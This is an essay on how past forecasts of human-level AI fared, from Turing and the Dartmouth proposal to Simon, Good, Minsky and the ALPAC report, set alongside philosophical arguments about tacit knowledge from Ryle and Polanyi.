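# The track record of forecasts of human-level AI, and the objection from tacit knowledge

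## What is being forecast, and what tacit knowledge is

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have predicted dates for it since 1950, and most of the predictions that have come due were wrong. Sceptics have argued for almost as long that such predictions were bound to fail because much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words, or have it only because they have bodies and live among other people. These sceptics also made claims about what machines would not do, which can be checked against events just as the optimists' dates can. Checking either kind of claim requires clear definitions, starting with "human-level".

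### What counts as human-level

The oldest yardstick is a conversation test. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine could pass without being able to do anybody's job. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked for more in 2014: their machine would have to equal or beat an ordinary person in most of the professions that people practise. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, tried to pin that definition down with numbers. His machine must

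- cover 95 per cent of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists,
- match the median worker in each of them,
- need no more than six months of training, and
- cost no more than 10,000 times what that worker costs.

Each of these numbers can be adjusted. Muehlhauser suggested that someone who cares about the job market might instead ask about 70 per cent of occupations, with a year of training, at the same cost as a human worker. He complained that published forecasts rarely define their target this precisely, so two people who name different years may not actually disagree.

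The forecast date can move by decades depending on what is being forecast, as a survey shows most clearly. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. (A machine that cost a thousand times a clerk's wage would fail this test, though it could count for Muehlhauser.) It also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. In the December 2024 round, which had 1,580 respondents, the forecast chance reached 50 per cent in 2042 for every task and in 2098 for every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The previous round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had a similar gap, with 2047 for every task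 and 2116 for every occupation, according to Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*.

This gap is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption by employers does not explain it, since the question about occupations concerned what would be technically possible. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, but think that differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, lists such effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that other writers had reported the earlier task date far more widely than the occupation date,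 which is why readers seldom notice the gap.

With a looser definition, the date can even be in the past. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers about "artificial general intelligence", which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 22.3 per cent of them said it already existed. The poll was small and reached different people from the AI Impacts survey, so the two differ in more than wording. But a forecast is close to useless without its definition, so the cases below include one for each forecast.

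### What makes a forecast scorable

A timeline forecast is a prediction of when some AI capability will exist, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. To score one, a judge also needs resolution criteria (conditions, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true) and a baseline to compare it with.

Resolution criteria are easy to get subtly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a standing panel of experts who forecast AI progress. One question was about a "rapid" scenario for 2030. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel's members to say, when the time came, that the world most closely resembled that scenario. This differs from a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain that 23 per cent of colleagues would pick the rapid scenario and also that they would be wrong. The institute first reported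 the figure as a plain probability, and corrected its wording after readers objected.

The baseline matters because a forecaster can look good or bad for reasons unrelated to skill. A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives 70 per cent to each of ten AI milestones, and only one arrives on time. The nine misses score 0.49 each and the one that arrives scores 0.09, for an average of 0.45. A person who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent every time would have averaged 0.25. A person who knew only that about one in ten such milestones arrives on time, and answered 10 per cent every time, would have averaged 0.09. That last forecaster used a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable cases.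 The set is called the reference class, and people can argue at length about what belongs in it. Choosing one is especially hard for human-level AI, because it arrives once or not at all, so any base rate has to come from other events that somebody judges similar enough.

Forecasts about AI also come in three grammatical forms, which differ in how they can be confirmed or refuted. "By 1985" is confirmed as soon as such a machine exists, and refuted only if 1985 ends without one. "Not before 1985" is refuted if a machine works in 1984, and confirmed only if 1985 arrives without one. "Never" could be refuted on any day, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. An optimist's "some day" has the opposite property, since it can be confirmed but never refuted. Many sceptical claims also carry a condition, stated or not, such as "never by this method", so a machine that succeeds by another method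 does not refute them.

Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to refute, since one outcome can flatly contradict a forecast only if the forecaster said 0 or 100 per cent. But probabilities can also reveal doubt that a verbal forecast hides. Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that he could "confidently predict" no HLMI within ten years, a "not before" forecast that fell due in 2026. In the same study he gave a 70 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 120 years, which he called unstable. If he meant to split the remaining 30 per cent evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave HLMI about a 15 per cent chance of arriving within the ten years, which is more doubt than most readers would infer from "confidently".

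An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and belief in its promises fall sharply because expectations weren't met. Historians usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Muehlhauser, who went back to the original predictions, placed the highest peak of hype between 1956 and 1973 and found that few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect after that. The second peak, in the early 1980s, seemed to him to be much more about commercially useful programs for narrow fields than about human-level AI. A winter is therefore a poor substitute for resolution criteria, because funders and researchers may have lost faith in something different from what a particular forecaster had promised.

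### Knowing how, knowing that, and knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge has two main philosophical sources, which later writers often merge. The earlier is *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a 1945 lecture by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, published in 1946. Ryle argued that no amount of knowing *that* something is the case adds up to knowing *how* to do something. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Giving him a further maxim about when to apply the others would not solve the problem, because he would have to know how to apply that one too.

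Ryle (1949) gives a fuller version of this argument in *The Concept of Mind*, using the same regress. If every intelligent act had to begin with the intelligent act of considering a rule, then considering that rule would first require considering another, and nobody could ever start. So at some point people must act well without consulting a rule. A witty person, for example, can make good jokes and spot bad ones but cannot give a recipe for them.

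Philosophers have contested the argument, especially since 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the view that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their side's main reply. People leaving a room use their knowledge that turning the doorknob opens the door, without first contemplating that fact. If using a fact requires no separate intelligent act, the regress does not start. Another difficulty is that a learner could watch a swimmer, hear an instructor say truly "that is a way you could swim", believe it, and still be unable to swim. Defenders answer that the learner knows the right fact but not in a practical way. Critics find this answer obscure, or suspect that it presupposes knowing how. One defender, Carlotta Pavese, models the practical way of knowing on a computer program, which breaks a task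 down into the smallest operations that a given system can already execute.

Ryle wrote in the lecture that it is always possible in principle to state the reasons why a skilled person tends to succeed. His point was that stating those reasons is a different accomplishment from succeeding.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, went further. His remark that "we can know more than we can tell" gave economists the name Polanyi's paradox, which they use to explain why so many tasks resisted programming. He had developed the idea in his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and two examples carry most of the weight in Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*. People can pick out a face they know among a million, and usually cannot say how. They can also ride a bicycle with no idea, or a wrong idea, of what keeps them upright. Physics does have an answer to the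 second puzzle. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius *r* proportional to the square of the speed *v* divided by the angle:

*r* ∝ *v*²/α

For small angles, the missing constant is one over the acceleration of gravity. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second and tilting about six degrees should therefore steer a curve with a radius of about 25 metres. Polanyi argues that nobody learns to cycle by memorising this rule.

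He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not correctly say which syllables they were. Charles Eriksen disputed the result for some years and then confirmed it. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn something without being able to report it. But the experimenters had a list of the shock syllables, so it is not evidence that what the subjects learned is impossible to state.

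Much of the later argument depends on this ambiguity. The claim can mean that a skilled person does not need to state the rules and perhaps cannot, or, more strongly, that nobody could ever state them. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, a critical guide to the concept, finds both readings in Polanyi and suggests that he may have used the strong one to impress and the weak one as a safe retreat. This criticism has some merit, although Polanyi (1962) openly conceded in *Tacit Knowing* that researchers might find out how cyclists keep their balance. He denied that such findings would give anyone the skill, because motion studies can identify the separate muscular acts but the learner still has to discover the knack of coordinating them.

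The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against the strong reading in 1968. He said a creature can know how to do something without being able to explain it, but only if an explanation exists, and the program of a machine that reproduced the behaviour would contain that explanation. LSE's guide replies that the program would explain only the machine. A mechanical watch and a quartz watch both tell the time, and taking one apart reveals little about the other. This reply defends a thesis about human minds, but to forecast a date, one only needs to consider what machines can do, as Muehlhauser insisted, whether or not they do it as people do.

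### Three claims that often travel together

"Tacit" covers at least three claims, and an essay on the blog Understanding Society, *Tacit knowledge*, happens to supply an example for each. A trainee doctor looks at an X-ray and sees patches of light and dark; years later the same doctor sees a lung with a tumour, and cannot fully codify what changed. Here the claim is that the knowledge *cannot be stated*. A basketball guard weaves through defenders to the basket, which suggests that some knowledge *needs a body*. And a guest who gets through a formal dinner without offence seems to have knowledge that *needs a society*, since what counts as an offence depends on the company. (The sociologist Harry Collins later named the last two somatic and collective tacit knowledge.)

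The claims are distinct, and a skill can fit one without fitting another. How to read an X-ray may be impossible to put into words, but the skill takes no balance or footwork. The cyclist's rule can be written in one line, but using it requires a body. Etiquette fills whole manuals, but a guest who has memorised one can still go wrong when the habits of the company change. Different evidence would also count against each claim. A machine with no body that showed the competence would refute the second, and one that acquired it without ever taking part in social life would refute the third. The first is harder to refute, because a machine might do the task perfectly while the knowledge behind it remained unstated.

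The strength of the objections depends on how engineers build the machine. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, consists of explicit symbols and hand-written rules. If the radiologist cannot say what a tumour looks like, the programmer cannot write the rules, and the first claim alone is enough to stop the project. In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples or feedback. The radiologist only has to mark which images show a tumour, and an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers until the program's answers match the marks. One reader of the blog essay replied that what people can codify depends on the language they codify it in, and that a statistical model can be perfectly explicit without translating into English. For machine learning, the first claim is no longer an obvious barrier, and the dispute shifts to the supply of examples. Images labelled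 by doctors are easy to collect, but it is less clear what the examples would be for keeping one's balance or for belonging to a community. It is also less clear whether text alone could supply them to a language model, a neural network that engineers first train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks.

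## The founders' forecasts, 1950 to 1970

### Turing's fifty years

The best-known early forecast with a date is in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer could play the imitation game so well that the average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He thought the computer would need about 10⁹ bits of storage, or 125 megabytes. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

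Turing conceded that he had no very convincing arguments for these beliefs, but he did have some arithmetic. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and guessed that most of it held visual memories, which a player of the game could largely do without. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷, and electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so the hardware did not worry him much. The programming did. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce

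60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

which is about enough to fill the store, provided that they never threw anything away.

Turing wanted a faster method than ordinary programming, which he described elsewhere in the paper as asking a person how he does something and translating the answer into instructions. That works only if the person can answer. Turing proposed writing a simple program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He noted that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine. The objection that skilled people cannot state their rules has much less force against this plan.

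No program had met Turing's mark by 2000. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran an online test in which each judge talked to one partner. With the best prompt they tried, the language model GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, while real people passed in 66 per cent. In 2025 they reported a test in Turing's three-player form, with a hidden person alongside the machine. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games after five minutes, so they were right in 27 per cent. With another model, Llama 3.1, they were right in 44 per cent.

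Both models had instructions to play a particular character. Without them, the models did much worse, and judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly 64 per cent of the time and Llama 62 per cent. Those rates fail the usual modern standard, under which judges should do no better than chance, but they are below Turing's ceiling of 70 per cent. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, exceeded that ceiling, with judges identifying it 77 per cent of the time.

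Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late, and with far more storage than he allowed. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times his figure. His other forecast, about how educated people would talk, is hard to score because he did not say whose opinion would settle it.

### The Dartmouth proposal

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester gave themselves much less time. In 1955 they asked for money to gather about ten researchers at Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. Their proposal, which gave the field the name "artificial intelligence", rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This conjecture directly contradicts the strong reading of Polanyi.

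Armstrong, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treats the Dartmouth proposal as one of five famous predictions in the field. The four men who wrote it expected a significant advance on at least one of a list of problems, including the use of language and the forming of concepts, though readers sometimes take it as a promise to build a thinking machine in a summer. They set no criterion for "significant", so nobody can say firmly that they failed, but McCarthy thought they had. Muehlhauser cites McCarthy's remark at a 2006 conference that the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

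### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, and Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had already designed an impressive program, the Logic Theorist, with the programmer J. C. Shaw. It found proofs for theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. It worked by trial and error guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. One heuristic was to compare the current state of a proof with the goal and prefer steps that narrowed the difference. According to *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of Simon's memoirs, Simon told his students after the Christmas holiday that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". When Simon wrote to Russell about the program, Russell replied that he wished he and Whitehead had known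 before they wasted ten years doing the work by hand.

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, and the text appeared as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations research, he said, had dealt with well-structured problems, which someone can write down in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of what executives decide is not like that, and they rely on judgment and intuition. Simon claimed that heuristic programs could now exhibit intuition too. The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show what he had to go on:

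- the Logic Theorist
- a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A
- a fair checkers player and several programs that knew the rudiments of chess
- a computer that designed small electric motors
- another that composed in the style of Palestrina.

He warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". Then he made four predictions for the next ten years.

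The first prediction was that a digital computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline. Sullivan (1997) points out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that the official title was not at stake, but this is a quibble, since Kasparov was widely regarded as the best human player.

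The next forecast was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The usual date for this is 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture. The conjecture, from the 1930s, was that three short equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, reports that the run took eight days and produced a proof of fifteen lines. He also describes a near miss in 1966, within the deadline, when a user steering an interactive program towards a known theorem noticed that one of the program's equations answered a related open question. Beeson does not count the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, because mathematicians had reduced the problem to 1,476 cases and the computer only checked them.

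On a strict reading, the prediction had not come true even in 1996. As Sullivan noted, EQP did not discover the theorem, because Robbins had already stated it. Both "discover" and "important" are matters of judgment, and Colton (2007) devoted much of a chapter to what should count as a discovery in mathematics before he assessed the prediction. *Fortune* magazine (1958) set no deadline, and said only that a computer might "someday" prove a brand-new theorem.

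Simon's third prediction, of music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", may have come true on time. A competent judge had already told Simon that the Palestrina imitations were aesthetically interesting. Beeson writes that the chess, music and theorem predictions all took forty years to come true. For music, he cites the composer David Cope, whose programs, Beeson claims, write pieces that even professors of music cannot tell from Mozart or Bach. But he concedes in a note that Simon's prediction required much less, and that computers had met its criterion much earlier. Beeson gives no date, and Simon did not say how many critics had to accept the music.

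The fourth prediction was that within ten years most psychologists' theories would be computer programs, or else "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like. Conversable Economist's version ends at "qualitative statements", which makes the prediction nearly trivial, since many psychological theories already were qualitative statements. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without explaining the terms. Simon and Newell answered that they meant exactly what people mean when they apply those words to humans.

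Psychologists took longer to accept the idea of the mind as a computer. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, and found that as late as 1969 it was running no simulations of thinking. The center owned a computer, which was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, but 56 of those hours went to debugging and maintenance. The idea became popular only after personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s. That is a weaker result than most theories being programs, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein do not count how many were.

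None of the four predictions was a forecast of human-level AI. Simon (1998) told the computer scientist William Rapaport in an email that they "had nothing to do with the Turing Test". Simon did make such a forecast in the speech, but without giving a year. He expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon did give a date in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". This may be the most quoted forecast in the history of AI, but people usually leave out the next sentence. Muehlhauser quotes the longer passage, in which Simon was working out which jobs people would hold in 1980. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work on rough ground (such as operating earth-moving equipment), some kinds of problem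 solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like HLMI.

The context shows that Simon did not expect machines to push people out of work by 1980, and anyone who quotes him as predicting that is wrong. But he still claimed that machines would be *able* to do any job by then, which was false in 1980. The two positions are consistent because comparative advantage can exist even when one party is better at everything. A chef who washes dishes faster than anyone else in the kitchen should still leave them to somebody else, because her time is worth more at the stove. In the same way, people could go on driving bulldozers even if machines drove them better. Simon's list of exceptions is still striking, since most of the jobs on it need a body or the company of other people.

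### Good and Minsky

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was unusual in giving error bars with his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed that it would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He thought that once it existed, it could design a better machine, and an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978, at a cost of about half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten.

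He argued from evolution rather than from chess. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that the hard part must be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more again, which could then be educated. The argument assumes that how long evolution took to reach a stage shows how hard that stage is to engineer. Even if it does, the argument gives no reason to think that anyone could build the lizard-level machine by the 1970s.

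By 1965 Good was speaking of an "ultraintelligent machine", which could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He thought one was more likely than not to appear before 2000. In 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His forecast date was 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. No such machine had appeared by 2004, the end of his range.

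Minsky, who went on to lead AI research at MIT, was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime, and the word "may" makes that forecast almost impossible to refute. He was more definite in 1967. Citing programs that played games, handled abstract mathematical problems and dealt with ordinary language, he said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by some point between 1992 and 1997, and it had not. Somebody could argue that language models have since made it true, depending on how one divides the intellect into compartments.

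A far more extreme forecast has been attributed to Minsky since November 1970, when *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Decades later he told an interviewer that Darrach had made the quotation up.

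The quotation should not count as Minsky's forecast. His denial would not settle much by itself, since he was embarrassed, but the article contains errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He imagined the machine roaming the moon for months, when according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the piece, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. Minsky's memory of his own views may also be unreliable. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest trace Muehlhauser could find of McCarthy saying anything like this dates from 1977, and of Minsky repeating it from 1981, after both men had seen the early hopes fail.

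### Why the founders were confident

The early programs worked, and they worked on tasks that people associate with cleverness. Few had expected a machine to prove theorems in logic, yet one was doing so within a few years of the first attempts. The founders could not yet see how much these successes depended on the choice of task. A proof in *Principia* starts from explicit axioms and moves by explicit rules, and any logician can check the result. Simon spoke as if the same methods would carry over to an executive acting on hunches, who has no explicit axioms or rules and whose conclusions can't be checked in this way. Simon recounts in the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* that, after the first programs, Newell worked increasingly on the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind.

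In a 1983 book quoted by Muehlhauser, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled that the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding the essence of great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellect. The scientists expected to find general principles in the game that they could apply elsewhere. Turing had been less sure. He knew that many people favoured chess as a starting point, but thought researchers should also try giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that somebody might have noticed that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else.

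Deep Blue settled the question in 1997, when it became the strongest chess player in the world but could do nothing else. Ryle's stupid chess player would have lost to any decent opponent, however many maxims he had memorised. A computer can overcome his difficulty by looking ahead through millions of positions, without anyone having stated what a grandmaster sees. People disagree about how much of Deep Blue's strength came from speed alone. Simon and Seirawan (1997) observed in *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* that it effectively followed only about four or five continuations at each move, because its procedures discarded the rest. But even a selective search relies on the rules of chess to define every possible move, and no rules do this for office politics.

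A third source of confidence was the belief that psychology would soon explain how people think, so that programmers could copy it. Most of the early researchers expected to have this explanation within years, according to a history by Harvey Newquist that Muehlhauser also quotes. McCarthy seems to have been similarly optimistic. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, though Moravec was writing 25 years later.

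### The people who were not convinced

Shannon, the founder of information theory, was cautious about AI even though he knew the field and had signed the Dartmouth proposal. At a panel discussion in 1961 he agreed that if the brain is a machine, a computer can in principle imitate it, but only once somebody can describe exactly what to imitate, which nobody could do. Pattern recognition, judgment and insight were proving unusually difficult for computers, and he suspected that they might need a new type of machine, in which a large group of components performs each function together and no single component has an easily described job. This fairly describes the neural networks that later succeeded. In 1963 he expected few spectacular results from such networks for a decade or two, and thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

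J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who worked on computing, wrote in 1960 about a partnership between people and computers, which he expected to occupy the years before machines could think on their own. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to first do thinking of military significance in 1980. That would leave about fifteen years to use the partnership, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Such a wide range was almost certain to include the right answer and was of little use for planning, but it was a more honest statement of what anyone knew than Good's error bars.

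At the 1961 panel, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read print faster than a person if it had the right program. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait: "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied for forty hours at the time, he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce. If he had studied for fewer than fifteen, mostly with Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might have believed those two instead. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to know. He considered Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique the most substantial one available.

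The optimists are also easier to find than the doubters. Muehlhauser reports that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level machines would arrive, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Only five of the 65 published forecasts he sorted by author were made by the earliest AI scientists before 1971. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists, 42 per cent said human-level machines were more than fifty years away. The founders' failed forecasts are therefore good evidence about the judgment of a few prominent, confident men, but weaker evidence about what the field as a whole believed.

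Against their own deadlines, the forecasts fared as follows, with delays counted to October 2026 where the event has not happened.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: judges identify the machine at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes | about 2000 | Met in the three-player form in 2025, with far more storage than he allowed | about 25 years |
| Turing, 1950: educated people speak of machines thinking without fear of contradiction | 2000 | No agreed test | cannot be scored |
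| Dartmouth proposal, 1955: a significant advance on at least one problem | summer 1956 | No agreed test; McCarthy was disappointed | cannot be scored |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | about 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but did not come up with it | at least 29 years |
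| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Met, at a date that depends on the critics | between none and about 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs or about programs | 1967 | Idea of mind as computer widespread from the late 1970s; "most" unproven | at least 10 years, if met |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work that people can | 1980 | Not met | 46 years so far |
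| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | Not met | 48 years so far |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Not met | 22 years so far, from the latest date |
| Minsky, 1967: few parts of the intellect beyond machines | about 1992 to 1997 | Missed; arguable since language models | about 25 years or more |
| *Life*, 1970: machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Did not happen, but Minsky denied the quotation | not counted |

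## The ALPAC and Lighthill reports and the first AI winter

While the founders' deadlines were running out, two governments asked outsiders whether this kind of research was worth funding. In 1966 an American committee published the ALPAC report on machine translation, and in 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a report on AI as a whole. Both reports were negative, and popular histories blame them for the first AI winter. They also contain forecasts, mostly that success would not come soon, which deserve the same scrutiny as Simon's.

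### What the American committee measured

John Pierce of Bell Labs, one of the doubters at the 1961 panel, chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Over ten years the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, mainly in the hope of translating Russian science into English. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), estimated the cost of translating 11 million Russian words a year, enough for 50 analysts who each read 1,000 words a day.

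| Method | Quality | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | good | $440,000 |
| Machine, with people correcting the output | fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | fair to good | $350,000 |
| People using glossaries made by computer | excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that used part-time translators | fair | $240,000 |
| Machine, uncorrected | unsatisfactory | a little over $80,000 |

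Uncorrected output was cheap to produce but slow to read, and the committee put a price on the delay. The saving *S* per 1,000 words, compared with human translation, was

*S* = *C*ₕ − *C*ₘ − *WN*(*T*ₘ − *T*ₕ),

where *C*ₕ and *C*ₘ are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is the hourly cost of a reader's time, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*ₘ and *T*ₕ are the hours needed to read each version. The committee's figures were $21.60, $7.63, $10, 0.16 hours and 0.08 hours, so the saving was $13.97 minus 80 cents for every reader. It disappeared at the eighteenth reader. One agency sent 175 copies of most of its translations.

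This result depends heavily on the reading times. The committee took them partly from an experiment by one of its members, John Carroll, in which people took twice as long to read machine output. Another study it cited found readers only 21 per cent slower. With that figure, machine translation would have saved money until a document had somewhere between 65 and 85 readers. It would still have cost more for a document with 175 readers, but the committee had no evidence that each of the 175 copies had a reader, and elsewhere it complained about translations that nobody read.

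The evidence on translation quality was stronger. Carroll had 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rate translated sentences for intelligibility from 1 to 9, without telling them which came from a machine. Three human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and three machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Hutchins (1996) judged that some of the appendices, Carroll's in particular, had as much impact as the report itself.

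Machine translation was also slow. A document took 109 days on average to pass through the main working system, run by the US Air Force, mostly because people had to correct and reassemble the text. By comparison, the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

The committee printed samples of machine translation from a Russian article on space biology. One program translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", and another translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Each is a possible reading of the Russian words. A human translator uses the subject to pick the right one, usually without noticing the choice, so it was hard to write a rule for it. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, had concluded by 1964 that translation would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" the text.

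Machine translation had looked more promising ten years earlier, when researchers used simple or selected text. In a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, a computer produced sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal", which were easier to read than the 1960s systems' translations of the biology article. The committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

### How the committee's forecast fared

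ALPAC used "machine translation" to mean producing useful text with no human help. It said there had been no such translation of general scientific writing and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought sudden success very unlikely but gave no date. Yngve told the committee that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but that nobody could say when.

ALPAC's case against funding rested as much on a lack of need as on doubts about feasibility. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee saw no sense in mechanising such a small, depressed trade. It said it might have felt differently if there had been a pressing need.

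The committee wanted the government to keep funding computational linguistics as a science. Some people feared that its report would end that funding too, so Pierce added an estimate that $2.5 million to $3 million a year would be reasonable. Funding for machine translation largely stopped. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions had machine translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Work never stopped completely, and Pangeanic, a translation company, cites a group at Wayne State University that continued.

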